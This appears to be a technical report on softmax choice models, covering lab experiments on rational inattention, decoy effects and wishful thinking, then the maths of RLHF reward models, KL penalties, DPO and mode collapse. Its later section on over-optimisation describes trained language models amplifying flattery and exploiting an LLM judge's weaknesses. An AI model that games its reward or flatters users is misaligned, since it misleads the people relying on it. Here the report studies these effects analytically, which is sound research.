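Someone who answers a question correctly 73 per cent of the time may have noisy tastes, may have decided that looking more closely was not worth the effort, or may have looked as closely as they could and still not seen clearly. All three explanations fit the same error rate, so experimenters have to change the problem and see how the errors change.

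In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed subjects a screen of 100 red and blue balls. In the simplest version, either 49 or 51 of the balls are red, and a subject earns a reward for choosing the action that matches the number of red balls. There is no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls would never be wrong. The journal version (Dean and Neligh, 2023) has the same main conclusions.

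Suppose the two states are equally likely and a subject is right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows what three explanations predict when the problem changes. With noisy tastes, the subject knows the state, but Gumbel noise disturbs the payoffs. With a fixed signal, the subject sees the state through bell-shaped noise that effort cannot reduce, and makes the best use of what they see. The third explanation is rational inattention with the entropy cost.

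| | Noisy tastes | Fixed signal | Rational inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the reward doubles | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| Right in the likelier state, if its prior rises to 0.7 | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| Right in the other state, with the same prior | 73% | 47% | 16% |
| Observer's belief in the likelier state after the matching choice | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| A new option can make an old one more popular | No | No | Yes |

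Doubling the reward does not separate noisy tastes from inattention, but adding an option does.

### A new option that makes people look

Dean and Neligh offered 28 people a safe option worth 50 points, with each point giving a 1 per cent chance of winning $20. A second option paid 52 or 55 points in one state and 30 or 40 in the other. With only these two options, people had little reason to look closely. A third option was then added, which paid 100 points in the state where the second option paid less, and nothing in the other.

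As Matějka and McKay had predicted, adding a third option made people choose the second more often. In the second option's good state, the share choosing it rose from 28.3 to 55.6 per cent. In its bad state, the share went from 4.8 to 6.6 per cent, which was not a significant change, so people were not simply choosing more carelessly from a longer menu. Neither noisy tastes nor a fixed signal can explain the increase. The sample is small, but the estimated share in the good state rose in all four versions of the payoffs.

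### Accuracy rises too slowly

A second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer from 5 to 95 points towards a $40 prize. The 52 subjects answered 50 questions at each of four rewards, and their accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent. Dean and Neligh found that 81 per cent of them showed no significant violation of the general theory, in which people weigh better decisions against some cost of information. This test is lenient, since someone who ignores the reward also passes.

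The entropy cost makes a much sharper prediction, that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the reward divided by λ. Accuracy of 67 per cent for a reward of 5 points implies a λ of about 7 points per nat. With that λ, people should make fewer than two mistakes in a million when the reward is 95 points. They actually got one in four answers wrong, which implies a λ of about 86.

This gap also appears within individuals, although averaging over people with different information costs could account for some of it. In 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same person, accuracy rose significantly too slowly 66 times and significantly too quickly 8 times. The stakes were also modest, because Dean and Neligh paid for only one question per person. A correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest.

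In 2013, Caplin and Dean had already used a similar display and found that people respond less to rewards than the entropy model predicts. Dean and Neligh collected their data on rewards in new sessions, so two separate sets of data now support the result, although Dean worked on both studies.

A more flexible cost function fits better. If the cost is mutual information raised to a power, the best-fitting power for this experiment is 4.2, so the marginal cost of information rises steeply. Replacing Shannon entropy with a generalised entropy fits about equally well, so we cannot tell from these data which change is correct.

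### Some states are harder to tell apart

Dean and Neligh also tested the entropy model's implication that all states are equally easy to tell apart. The 23 subjects could win $10 by judging whether the number of red balls was in the upper or lower half of a range around 50. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball the number was away from 50, whereas the model predicts no change.

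To account for this, Dean and Neligh added a separate cost for distinguishing neighbouring numbers. Models with this cost best described 73 per cent of subjects, compared with 17 per cent for the plain entropy model. When they also let the cost depend on a power of mutual information, they estimated that power at 0.94, close to the original model's value of 1. Because the reward never changed in this experiment, the estimate is weak evidence against the much higher power estimated from the experiment with varied rewards.

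The entropy model did better when the prior changed. In this experiment, 54 people had to tell 47 red balls from 53 for a $10 prize, and they took the prior into account. As the prior of one state rose from 0.5 to 0.85, accuracy in that state rose from 77 to 91 per cent, while accuracy in the other fell from 71 to 49 per cent.

The evidence on locally invariant posteriors was mixed. Subjects should stop learning once the prior moves outside their revealed posteriors, but only about 30 per cent did so, compared with 0 to 13 per cent of those who should have continued. Among subjects who should have kept learning, posteriors changed significantly in only one of six comparisons, but some comparisons involved as few as eight people and could easily have missed a real change. Even if the predictions had held fully, the results would not have singled out the entropy cost.

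### Different people, different costs

Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, looked for the cost function that best describes each person. Their 81 subjects had to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, again without a time limit. The reward for a correct answer ranged from a 1 per cent to a 100 per cent chance of a prize of $10 or $20. With five equally likely answers, the entropy model predicts accuracy of

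exp(r/λ) / (4 + exp(r/λ)) for a reward of r.

Seventy subjects behaved consistently with rational inattention, but only 42 of them became detectably more accurate when rewards were higher. Dewan and Neligh fitted nine models to the data from each of these 42.

| Best-fitting cost of information | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Mutual information (Shannon entropy) | 19 |
| A fixed cost for looking properly | 10 |
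| Tsallis entropy | 7 |
| A cost for the precision of a bell-shaped signal | 6 |

The entropy model best described more subjects than any other model did, but still fewer than a quarter of the 81. Each subject saw each reward only once, so the data often cannot distinguish a steep curve from a sudden jump. For 29 of the 42, a test could not rule out a jump.

The variety matters because an average over a group can follow a curve that no member follows. Imagine a task with two equally likely answers, in which each person guesses when the reward is below a personal threshold and counts everything when it is above. If the share of people with thresholds below r is

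(exp(r/λ) − 1) / (exp(r/λ) + 1),

then the group's average accuracy is exactly 1/(1 + exp(−r/λ)). This is the entropy model's prediction for one person, although everyone in the group has a fixed cost. Only repeated choices by the same person at several rewards can reveal the difference.

### Decisions against the clock

Limiting time is a more direct way to vary how much thought goes into a choice. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people a set of visual puzzles online. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, only one correct. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, people faced 285 trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know a trial's length in advance, so they could not choose a strategy to suit it.

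Ortega and Stocker fitted the tilting rule with a base distribution over answers, a set of utilities for each puzzle, and a value of β for each time limit. The fitted β rose roughly with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount to β. With less time, people more often chose answers that had frequently been right before, and the all-black and all-white answers.

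The base distribution improved the fit. The average KL divergence of people's choice frequencies from the model was 0.035 bits with the base and 0.050 bits for a plain softmax rule. Some improvement was expected, because Ortega and Stocker calculated the base from the same choices they used to measure the fit. But the pattern of errors also supports a base. Habitual answers became more common when people had less time, whereas under plain softmax all eight answers should become closer to equally likely.

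The good fit is less impressive than it may seem, because the utilities were also estimated. Five puzzles with three time limits and eight answers give 105 independent choice frequencies, and the model has 44 adjustable parameters, including those for the base. The model's main testable assumption is that one set of utilities per puzzle applies at all three time limits, with only β changing.

This claim would not hold for a person who uses rejection sampling until time runs out, because stopping the sampling early does not have the same effect as lowering β. Ortega and Stocker compared their model with plain softmax but not with a sampler. An experiment with known utilities and several time limits could distinguish their model from a sampler.

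### Decoys

None of these experiments tests how people compare options with several features. Suppose apartment A is closer to work and apartment B is cheaper. Adding a third apartment that resembles A but is slightly worse in every respect often makes people more likely to choose A over B, which is called the attraction effect. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when a new option makes it look moderate. In the similarity effect, a new option draws choices mainly from the option it resembles, as the blue bus does.

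Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found context effects in perceptual judgements, such as which rectangle has the largest area. They define the attraction effect as people choosing X more often with a decoy that favours X than with one that favours Y, and choosing Y more often with the decoy that favours Y. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) rules this out because it fixes the odds of X over Y, so replacing one decoy with the other must move both shares in the same direction.

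The remedies for the red bus problem do not explain the attraction effect. Suppose A and B are each worth 1 and the decoy is worth 0. In a nested logit model with A and the decoy in the same nest, β_k = 2 and μ = 1, adding the decoy lowers the odds of A over B from 1 to 0.94. The model treats the decoy as a substitute for A, so it predicts the opposite of the attraction effect. Rational inattention with an entropy cost predicts no effect if the person knows from the start that the decoy is worse than A in every state, because they would never choose the decoy and its presence would give them no reason to learn more.

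Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, describe a psychological model that does predict the effect. In this model, an option's appeal is a weighted sum of its advantages over each of the others, with more weight on comparisons between similar options. The decoy is similar to A but worse, so A's advantage over it gets a large weight and raises A's appeal.

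Researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce it, across 23 kinds of product, and got reliable effects only 11 times. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made it much weaker. In the same year, Shane Frederick and two colleagues argued that it occurs only when numbers describe the options. For example, it did not appear when people chose between pictures of fruit and the decoy was a mouldy apple.

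Other researchers have since produced the attraction effect with bar charts and shapes, but small changes in presentation can reverse it. *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect* reports opposite results for the same rectangles arranged in a row and in a triangle. The paper's hypothesis is that the triangle makes it harder to see that the decoy is worse.

Hasan and colleagues varied several of these factors in one experiment on choices between apartments. They found a robust attraction effect overall. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on whether the layout grouped the information by apartment or by feature. Earlier experiments had suggested that this grouping was decisive.

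*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, distinguishes between relative and absolute shares. Suppose A and B each have 50 per cent of choices, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 50 for A, 45 for B and 5 for the decoy. A's relative share, meaning its share of the choices that went to A or B, has risen to 52.6 per cent, which violates IIA. But A's absolute share is unchanged, so a random utility model could still fit if the people who take the decoy would otherwise have chosen B.

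In the meta-analysis, all three context effects robustly changed relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects changed absolute shares only weakly. The evidence against the softmax rule is therefore much stronger than the evidence against random utility in general. Most of the studies used similar arrangements of features, so the results may not carry over to other menus.

### Do people believe what pleases them?

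Wishful thinking is hard to demonstrate because an optimist may have good information. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in five experiments with 1,714 people, reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. On each trial, people had to identify which of two patterns they had seen. In the first four experiments, one pattern carried a one-in-three risk of a mild electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the person answered. The threat switched between the patterns, so a general preference for one of them could not explain the results.

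| Threat | People | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Bonus for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 | €1 or €20 |
| Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 | £0.10 or £8 |
| Loss of £1, memory task | 426 | 4.3 | £0.05 or £10 |
| Loss of £1, dot task | 407 | 8.5 | £0.05 or £10 |

On average, people were right on 78.1 per cent of safe patterns and 69.8 per cent of threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. If fear had only made people careless, they would have been less accurate on both.

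In the shock experiment, people also reported their confidence. The threatening pattern appeared half the time, but the average probability they gave it was 48.6 per cent. Tilted beliefs can explain this small but statistically significant difference, whereas Bayesian updating cannot. The accuracy gap was also larger when the patterns were harder to distinguish, as tilting predicts.

In one model of wishful thinking, people weigh the comfort of a false belief against the bonus they may lose and a quadratic penalty for distortion. Engelmann and colleagues, who proposed the model, therefore expected a larger bonus to reduce wishful thinking. But raising the bonus by factors of 20 to 200 had no significant overall effect on it. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was larger, so they had noticed the change.

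A KL penalty need not predict a reduction, however. In Caplin and Leahy's model, people enjoy anticipating the bonus as well as avoiding the threat. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the pattern was safe. Let M be the utility of the bonus and z the expected loss from a threatening pattern. A wishful thinker answers "safe" if

p exp(βM) + (1 − p) exp(−βz) > p + (1 − p) exp(β(M − z)).

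Moving everything to the left and factoring gives

(exp(βM) − 1) × [ p − (1 − p) exp(−βz) ] > 0.

The first factor is positive for any bonus, so the person answers "safe" whenever p/(1 − p) exceeds exp(−βz), whatever the size of the bonus. A larger bonus makes them more eager to believe their answer is right, but the effect is the same for both answers.

The same formula predicts the effect of the loss's size less accurately. If a loss of £0.10 shifts the log-odds at which someone answers "safe" by 0.1, a loss of £5 should shift them by 5, so the person would answer "safe" unless the odds in favour of a threat were above 148 to 1. In the experiment, raising the loss fifty-fold widened the accuracy gap by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

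The fifth experiment also conflicts with tilting. Engelmann and colleagues told 300 people that one pattern would lose them £0.50 from an initial £16, and another 300 that one pattern would gain them £0.50. The possible earnings were the same in both groups. People facing losses showed a gap of about 14 points in the wishful direction, while people facing gains showed a gap of about 5 points in the opposite direction. A tilted belief depends only on differences between payoffs, so a single positive β cannot produce both results. Some of the pessimism about gains may be hedging, because answering "no gain" offers a chance of the bonus when the gain does not come. This could also explain why earlier experiments, most of which involved gains, gave mixed results.

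Bonuses did reduce wishful thinking when effort could produce better evidence. In the dot task, people could count the dots, and a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who said they sometimes counted. Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit set by the evidence, but cannot go beyond it. This fits their results better than any smooth penalty, whether quadratic or KL, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

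### People and language models on the same task

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted a softmax rule to people and language models playing the same game. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, then has to name the biased one. The researchers analysed 4,600 games by 46 people and at least 1,400 games for each model and setting.

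In the fitted rule, each button has a base probability that represents habit, and the player tilts it by κ times the logarithm of the button's probability of being the biased one. A memory parameter accounts for players who give too much weight to early or recent evidence. With perfect memory and no habits, κ = 1 corresponds to answering from a single mental sample, and a very large κ corresponds to always naming the most probable button.

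People named the right button in about 61 per cent of games, compared with 67.8 per cent for the best possible strategy. The best language models, which included GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people but made different mistakes. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing uninformative buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Models that reasoned at length before answering lost 5.1 points by pressing uninformative buttons and 2.9 by drawing the wrong conclusion.

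Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning usually raised κ and brought the memory parameter closer to perfect memory. It reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from poor button presses by only 3.0. The Centaur models, which were trained on records of human choices, did not play like people and performed near chance.

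For every model and for people, the fitted rule predicted choices in new games better than a record of how often each player chose each button, but that baseline is easy to beat. The researchers fitted all the people together as if they were one player, so the softmax curve for people may partly be an average over different strategies, as with the fixed-cost group above.

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity as it chooses. Guiomar and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are public, during a game in which the evidence first favoured one button and later another. With high reasoning effort, the model's activity moved from a pattern typical of choosing the first button to one typical of choosing the second. With low effort, it stayed near the first pattern, as predicted from the parameters fitted to the model's choices. This is a correlation from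 a single example game. To show that the model uses these patterns to choose, researchers would have to alter them and see whether its choices change.

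## How is the rule used to learn from human choices and to train language models?

An observer can use a softmax rule to infer a chooser's utilities from their choices. The chooser's goal takes the place of the unknown state, and the rule gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choice under each possible goal. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior over goals to give a posterior.

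Suppose someone chooses between the sure option, worth 1, and the risky one, which pays a prize with probability 0.3. The observer initially thinks the prize is equally likely to be worth 3 or 6 to the person, which would make the risky option worth 0.9 or 1.8 on average. The observer then sees the person choose the sure option.

| Assumed β | Plays safe if the prize is worth 3 | Plays safe if the prize is worth 6 | Posterior that the prize is worth 3 |
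|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.310 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 |

The choice is almost no evidence of the person's goal if β = 0.1, but close to proof if β = 10. If β is actually 1, a person who values the prize at 6 still plays safe 31 per cent of the time. An observer who sees that safe choice and assumes β = 10 will be nearly certain of the wrong goal.

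More data can make this worse. Suppose that person chooses ten times and takes the risk seven times, which is about what the rule predicts. An observer who assumes β = 1 correctly favours a prize worth 6, by 2.8 to 1. An observer who assumes β = 10 favours a prize worth 3 by about a million to one, because with that β someone who valued the prize at 6 would hardly ever choose the safe option, and this person chose it three times.

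The observer could avoid the mistake by estimating β as well. Choosing the risky option seven times in ten gives log-odds of 0.847, which fits a prize worth 6 if β = 1.06 but fits a prize worth 3 only if β is negative. It would also help to let the prize take any value. With β fixed at 10, the observer would then estimate the risky option's advantage at a tenth of its true size, but with the right sign.

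### Goals behind sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. For each candidate reward function, the observer solves the soft Bellman equation and multiplies the resulting probabilities of the actions the person took. The observer then compares these products across the candidates. Rust estimated Harold Zurcher's costs this way, although economists use a different name for the method.

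In the earlier two-day problem, a person could take the sure option today or wait, learn the state, and choose tomorrow. With β = 1, they wait with probability 0.541 if the prize is worth 3 and 0.737 if it is worth 6. An observer who sees them wait should therefore raise the probability that the prize is worth 6 from 0.5 to 0.577, even though the person has not yet gambled.

Random errors can make goals easier to infer. Someone who never erred and valued the prize at 3 would always play safe in the one-day choice, so an observer would learn only that the risky option is worth less than 1 to them. A softmax chooser who values the prize the same takes the risk 47.5 per cent of the time, and an observer who knows β can calculate from that frequency how far below 1 the risky option's value is.

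Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose the person in the two-day problem is short-sighted and gives tomorrow no weight. Waiting then looks worthless to them, so they wait with probability 0.269 however much they want the prize. An observer who assumes foresight and β = 1 cannot account for a probability this low. A far-sighted person would wait with probability 0.384 even if the prize were infinitely bad, because they could still take the sure option tomorrow. The observer's best-fitting estimate is therefore that the prize is infinitely bad, even if the person wants to win it very much.

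An observer who knew about the short-sightedness would ignore the waiting and learn about the prize from tomorrow's choices. So an observer can recover the goal if they know what kind of error to expect. Learning both from behaviour alone is much harder. Tilting by β with utilities U gives the same probabilities as tilting by −β with utilities −U, so any softmax behaviour fits both a person who usually gets what they want and one who wants the opposite and usually fails. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general point in 2018, and argued that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Ruling those out requires something more, such as an assumption that people are more likely to choose what they prefer, or the bets with known odds that Strzalecki used to separate beliefs from tastes.

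### Turning comparisons into rewards

Developers of language models usually ask people for comparisons instead of watching them act. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard model of these choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a reward r and sets

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

This is the softmax rule for two options, with β absorbed into the units of r. If raters prefer response A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C 88 per cent of the time, the reward gaps are 1 and 2. The gap between A and C is therefore 3, so the rule predicts that raters will prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time. For language models, r is a neural network called the reward model, and training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

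The Bradley–Terry model treats all disagreement as noise. If 73 per cent of raters always prefer x and the rest always prefer y, the reward gap is 1, the same as if every rater chose x 73 per cent of the time. Disagreement between raters is common. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which raters agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time. The reward model cannot represent a lasting minority view, and a system that maximises the reward will always choose what the majority prefers.

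The red bus problem also affects reward models. According to Pitis, Xu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward model trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption systematically misranks responses when the candidates include many near-duplicates of one kind of response. Grouping similar responses into nests might help, but Pitis knew of no one who had developed this for language models.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

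The next step is to train a language model to earn high rewards. The model might exploit errors in the reward model, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the one they started with. For a given prompt, let q(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y and p(y) the new model's. Training maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − λ KL(p, q).

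This is the opening section's deliberation problem with answers as options, so the best possible p is the tilted distribution

t(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Machine-learning papers usually write β for the penalty rate. In this report's notation, the penalty rate is λ, and a low λ corresponds to a high β.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r(y)/λ) as the likelihood, and the ideal model as the posterior. Without the penalty, the ideal model would produce only the highest-scoring answer or answers. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because variety in itself does not raise expected reward. They also point to methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution without any reinforcement learning and work about as well. From this they conclude that the method succeeds because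 it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

The Bayesian reading separates the distribution the developer wants from the method used to approximate it. Training is one such method, and rejection sampling from the starting model is another. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

On this reading, however, the "likelihood" still expresses what someone wants rather than evidence about anything, as in the wishful thinker's tilted belief, and its strength depends on a λ that someone chose. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on such settings. They also note that it does not explain why, in one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. That pattern may be less puzzling than they suggest, since tilting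 produces exactly this law when scores are normally distributed.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by solving the tilting formula for the reward:

r(y) = λ log( t(y)/q(y) ) + λ log Z.

The sum Z runs over every possible answer, and *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) notes that this makes it intractable. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two rewards:

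r(x) − r(y) = λ [ log( t(x)/q(x) ) − log( t(y)/q(y) ) ].

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Substituting it, and writing p for the model in training in place of the ideal t, gives

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp( −λ [ log( p(x)/q(x) ) − log( p(y)/q(y) ) ] )).

Developers then adjust p to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose the starting model gives x a probability of 0.2 and y a probability of 0.4, and raters prefer x 73 per cent of the time. To match that rate, the expression after the minus sign must equal 1. The odds of x over y then rise from 0.5 to 1.36 if λ = 1, and to about 11,000 if λ = 0.1.

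The method can go wrong in two ways. The formula contains only the ratio of p(x) to p(y), so halving both probabilities leaves the fit unchanged, and the lost probability can go to answers nobody compared. And if every rater in the data prefers x, the fit keeps improving as this ratio grows, whatever the value of λ, so the penalty no longer keeps the model near its starting point.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* approaches the same tilted distribution differently, by sampling answers, weighting each one by exp(advantage / penalty rate), and fitting the model to the weighted answers. Its training objective has no separate KL term because the weights already include the penalty's effect.

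### How a small reward gap removes variety

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give any of three answers, with rewards of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. Under Bradley–Terry, raters prefer the better of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.05 only 51 per cent of the time. The table shows the ideal model at several penalty rates.

| Penalty rate λ | β | Reward 1.00 | Reward 0.95 | Reward 0.90 |
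|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At λ = 0.01, a near-tie among raters becomes odds of 148 to 1. This distribution is the optimum of the training objective, so the odds don't indicate a failure in training.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general. Mode collapse is the tendency of a trained model to give only one or a few of the many good answers available. The analysis depends on the fact that tilting multiplies the odds between two answers by the exponential of their reward gap divided by λ.

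GX-Chen and colleagues observe that when the penalty rate λ is as low as 0.001, even small differences in reward leave effectively one solution. When two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so their odds stay the same as in the starting model. For example, if three correct answers with equal rewards start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, they stay in that proportion at every λ, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rare answers more likely relative to the common one.

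*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every answer that starts with a positive probability keeps a positive probability. That is correct, but the third answer in the last row of the table would appear, on average, about once in 22,000 responses.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward. They pick a good answer z that the starting model often gives, and treat every other good answer y as if its reward were

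r(z) + λ [ log q(z) − log q(y) ].

If the three correct answers above have a reward of 1 and λ is 0.1, the second gets a bonus of 0.23 and the third 0.45, which makes all three equally likely in the ideal model. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without reducing quality. It requires a rule for deciding which answers are good, and it ignores differences in reward among them, which does harm only if the differences are real rather than noise.

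Reversing the divergence is a less complete remedy. If the penalty is λ KL(q, p), the ideal probability of an answer is λq(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy still gets nearly all the probability once the reward gap is large enough relative to λ. With three answers equally likely under q, two of which trail the best by the same reward gap, the best reaches 99 per cent when the gap is about 66 times λ, compared with 5.3 times λ under the usual penalty.

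*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the ideal model chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The three answers in the table would then have probabilities of 0.351, 0.333 and 0.316. As with any proportional rule, these probabilities depend on where the developer sets the zero point of the reward scale.

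### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

The KL penalty is also supposed to limit the damage from a flawed reward. Tilting raises the frequency of whatever goes with high scores, including faults. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an exact formula for this. If g(y) measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, the average of g changes by

Cov( g, exp(βr) ) / Z,

where the covariance is taken under the starting model.

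The effect on a trait therefore depends on how the trait varies with the exponential of the reward, which at high β depends mostly on the best-scoring answers. Suppose 50 per cent of the starting model's answers are plain and score 1, 40 per cent are clumsy flattery and score 0, and 10 per cent are skilful flattery and score 2. Flattering answers then score 0.4 on average. With β = 1, tilting cuts their share from 50 to 46 per cent, so a developer who tested only mild training would conclude that the reward discourages flattery. With β = 3, tilting raises their share from 50 to 80 per cent.

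A stronger penalty limits this kind of drift, but it also limits real improvement. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reviews the early evidence and reports that explicit penalties did no better than stopping early. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, they increased the score from the flawed reward model but not the true reward.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found something similar in newer models. Llama-3.1-8B learned from the scores of a judge built on Qwen3-14B, with KL penalty rates of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. With a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, the trained models all exploited the judge's weaknesses to a similar degree at every penalty rate. This is poor support for relying on KL to correct a bad reward, although the test covered only one judge and one starting model, and a high enough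 penalty must prevent any change at all.

### Do current methods keep the penalty?

Much recent training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that this weakens the case for the penalty on moving away from the starting model, because a learned reward model is reliable only near the kinds of answers it was trained on, while a checker is right about any answer. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

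*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a leading open model at the time, describes KL penalties of different strengths for different subjects, and says that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later release, follows supervised training with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and attributes essentially all its gains to better data and training environments. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and training reduces its KL divergence from a teacher model. The teacher replaces the tilted distribution as the target, and no reward is needed.

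Other methods keep the penalty but change it during training:

- *FG-ExPO* (2026) relaxes it on batches of questions the model finds hard and tightens it on easy ones.
- *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) measures divergence from a moving average of the model's own past versions.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with a rate of 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps, and drops it after 80.

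The last of these papers compared its schedule with using no penalty. On a small Gemma 4 model, the schedule gave about 2 per cent better accuracy, and the model kept improving for longer. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without the penalty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a rate of 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a small model that learned from its own confidence.

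Another common change is to reset the reference to the latest version of the model. In the ideal case, this only alters the strength of the tilt, because tilting twice by exp(r/λ) is the same as tilting once by exp(2r/λ). *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this equivalence for any number of rounds, so ten rounds at λ = 0.1 give the same model as one round at λ = 0.01. A penalty with a moving reference therefore limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can move from its starting point.

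Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that there is little consensus among the training recipes for leading open models, even on which objective to optimise. Many laboratories do not publish their recipes, so the open models may not be typical.

### How close do trained models come to the ideal?

When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal model is easy to describe. If the starting model is right with probability A, the ideal model is right with probability

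A exp(β) / (1 − A + A exp(β)),

and it keeps the starting model's proportions among the right answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing the accuracy and working out β from it. A target of 90 per cent requires β = 4.4 if A is 0.1, but only 2.2 if A is 0.5, so the same penalty rate means different things for different starting models. As β grows, the ideal approaches the "filtered" model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

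Typical settings go far beyond these values. A penalty rate of 0.005 corresponds to β = 200, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 10^87. A model that fit the formula exactly would almost never be wrong on any training question that the starting model had a realistic chance of answering. Real models still make mistakes, so training at such settings does not reach the optimum that the formula describes.

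Dymetman cites further evidence from several studies in which training improved accuracy on a single try but reduced success over many tries, sometimes to below the starting model's level. The ideal model is at least as likely as the starting model to answer any given question correctly, so it must also be at least as likely to succeed at least once in k tries. Some of the loss could come from testing on new questions, to which the ideal for the training questions doesn't apply, but exact tilting on the training questions cannot reduce success on those same questions.

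Whether mode collapse comes from the training target itself depends on the rewards. When rewards differ slightly among good answers, the target has little variety, as GX-Chen and colleagues say. When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, the target is as varied as the starting model's right answers, and any further narrowing comes from how training approaches that target.

One cause is that the model may be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which are right if the first and last digits match. The trained model chooses the last digit from the middle one alone, so it cannot copy the first. At β = 5, it gives 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous digit. At β = 10, it gives 97 per cent to 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49 per cent to the six right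 answers other than 000, 111 and 222. Large language models are far more flexible, but Dymetman found that collapse can also occur in the toy problem when the model can represent the target, because of the path that training takes.

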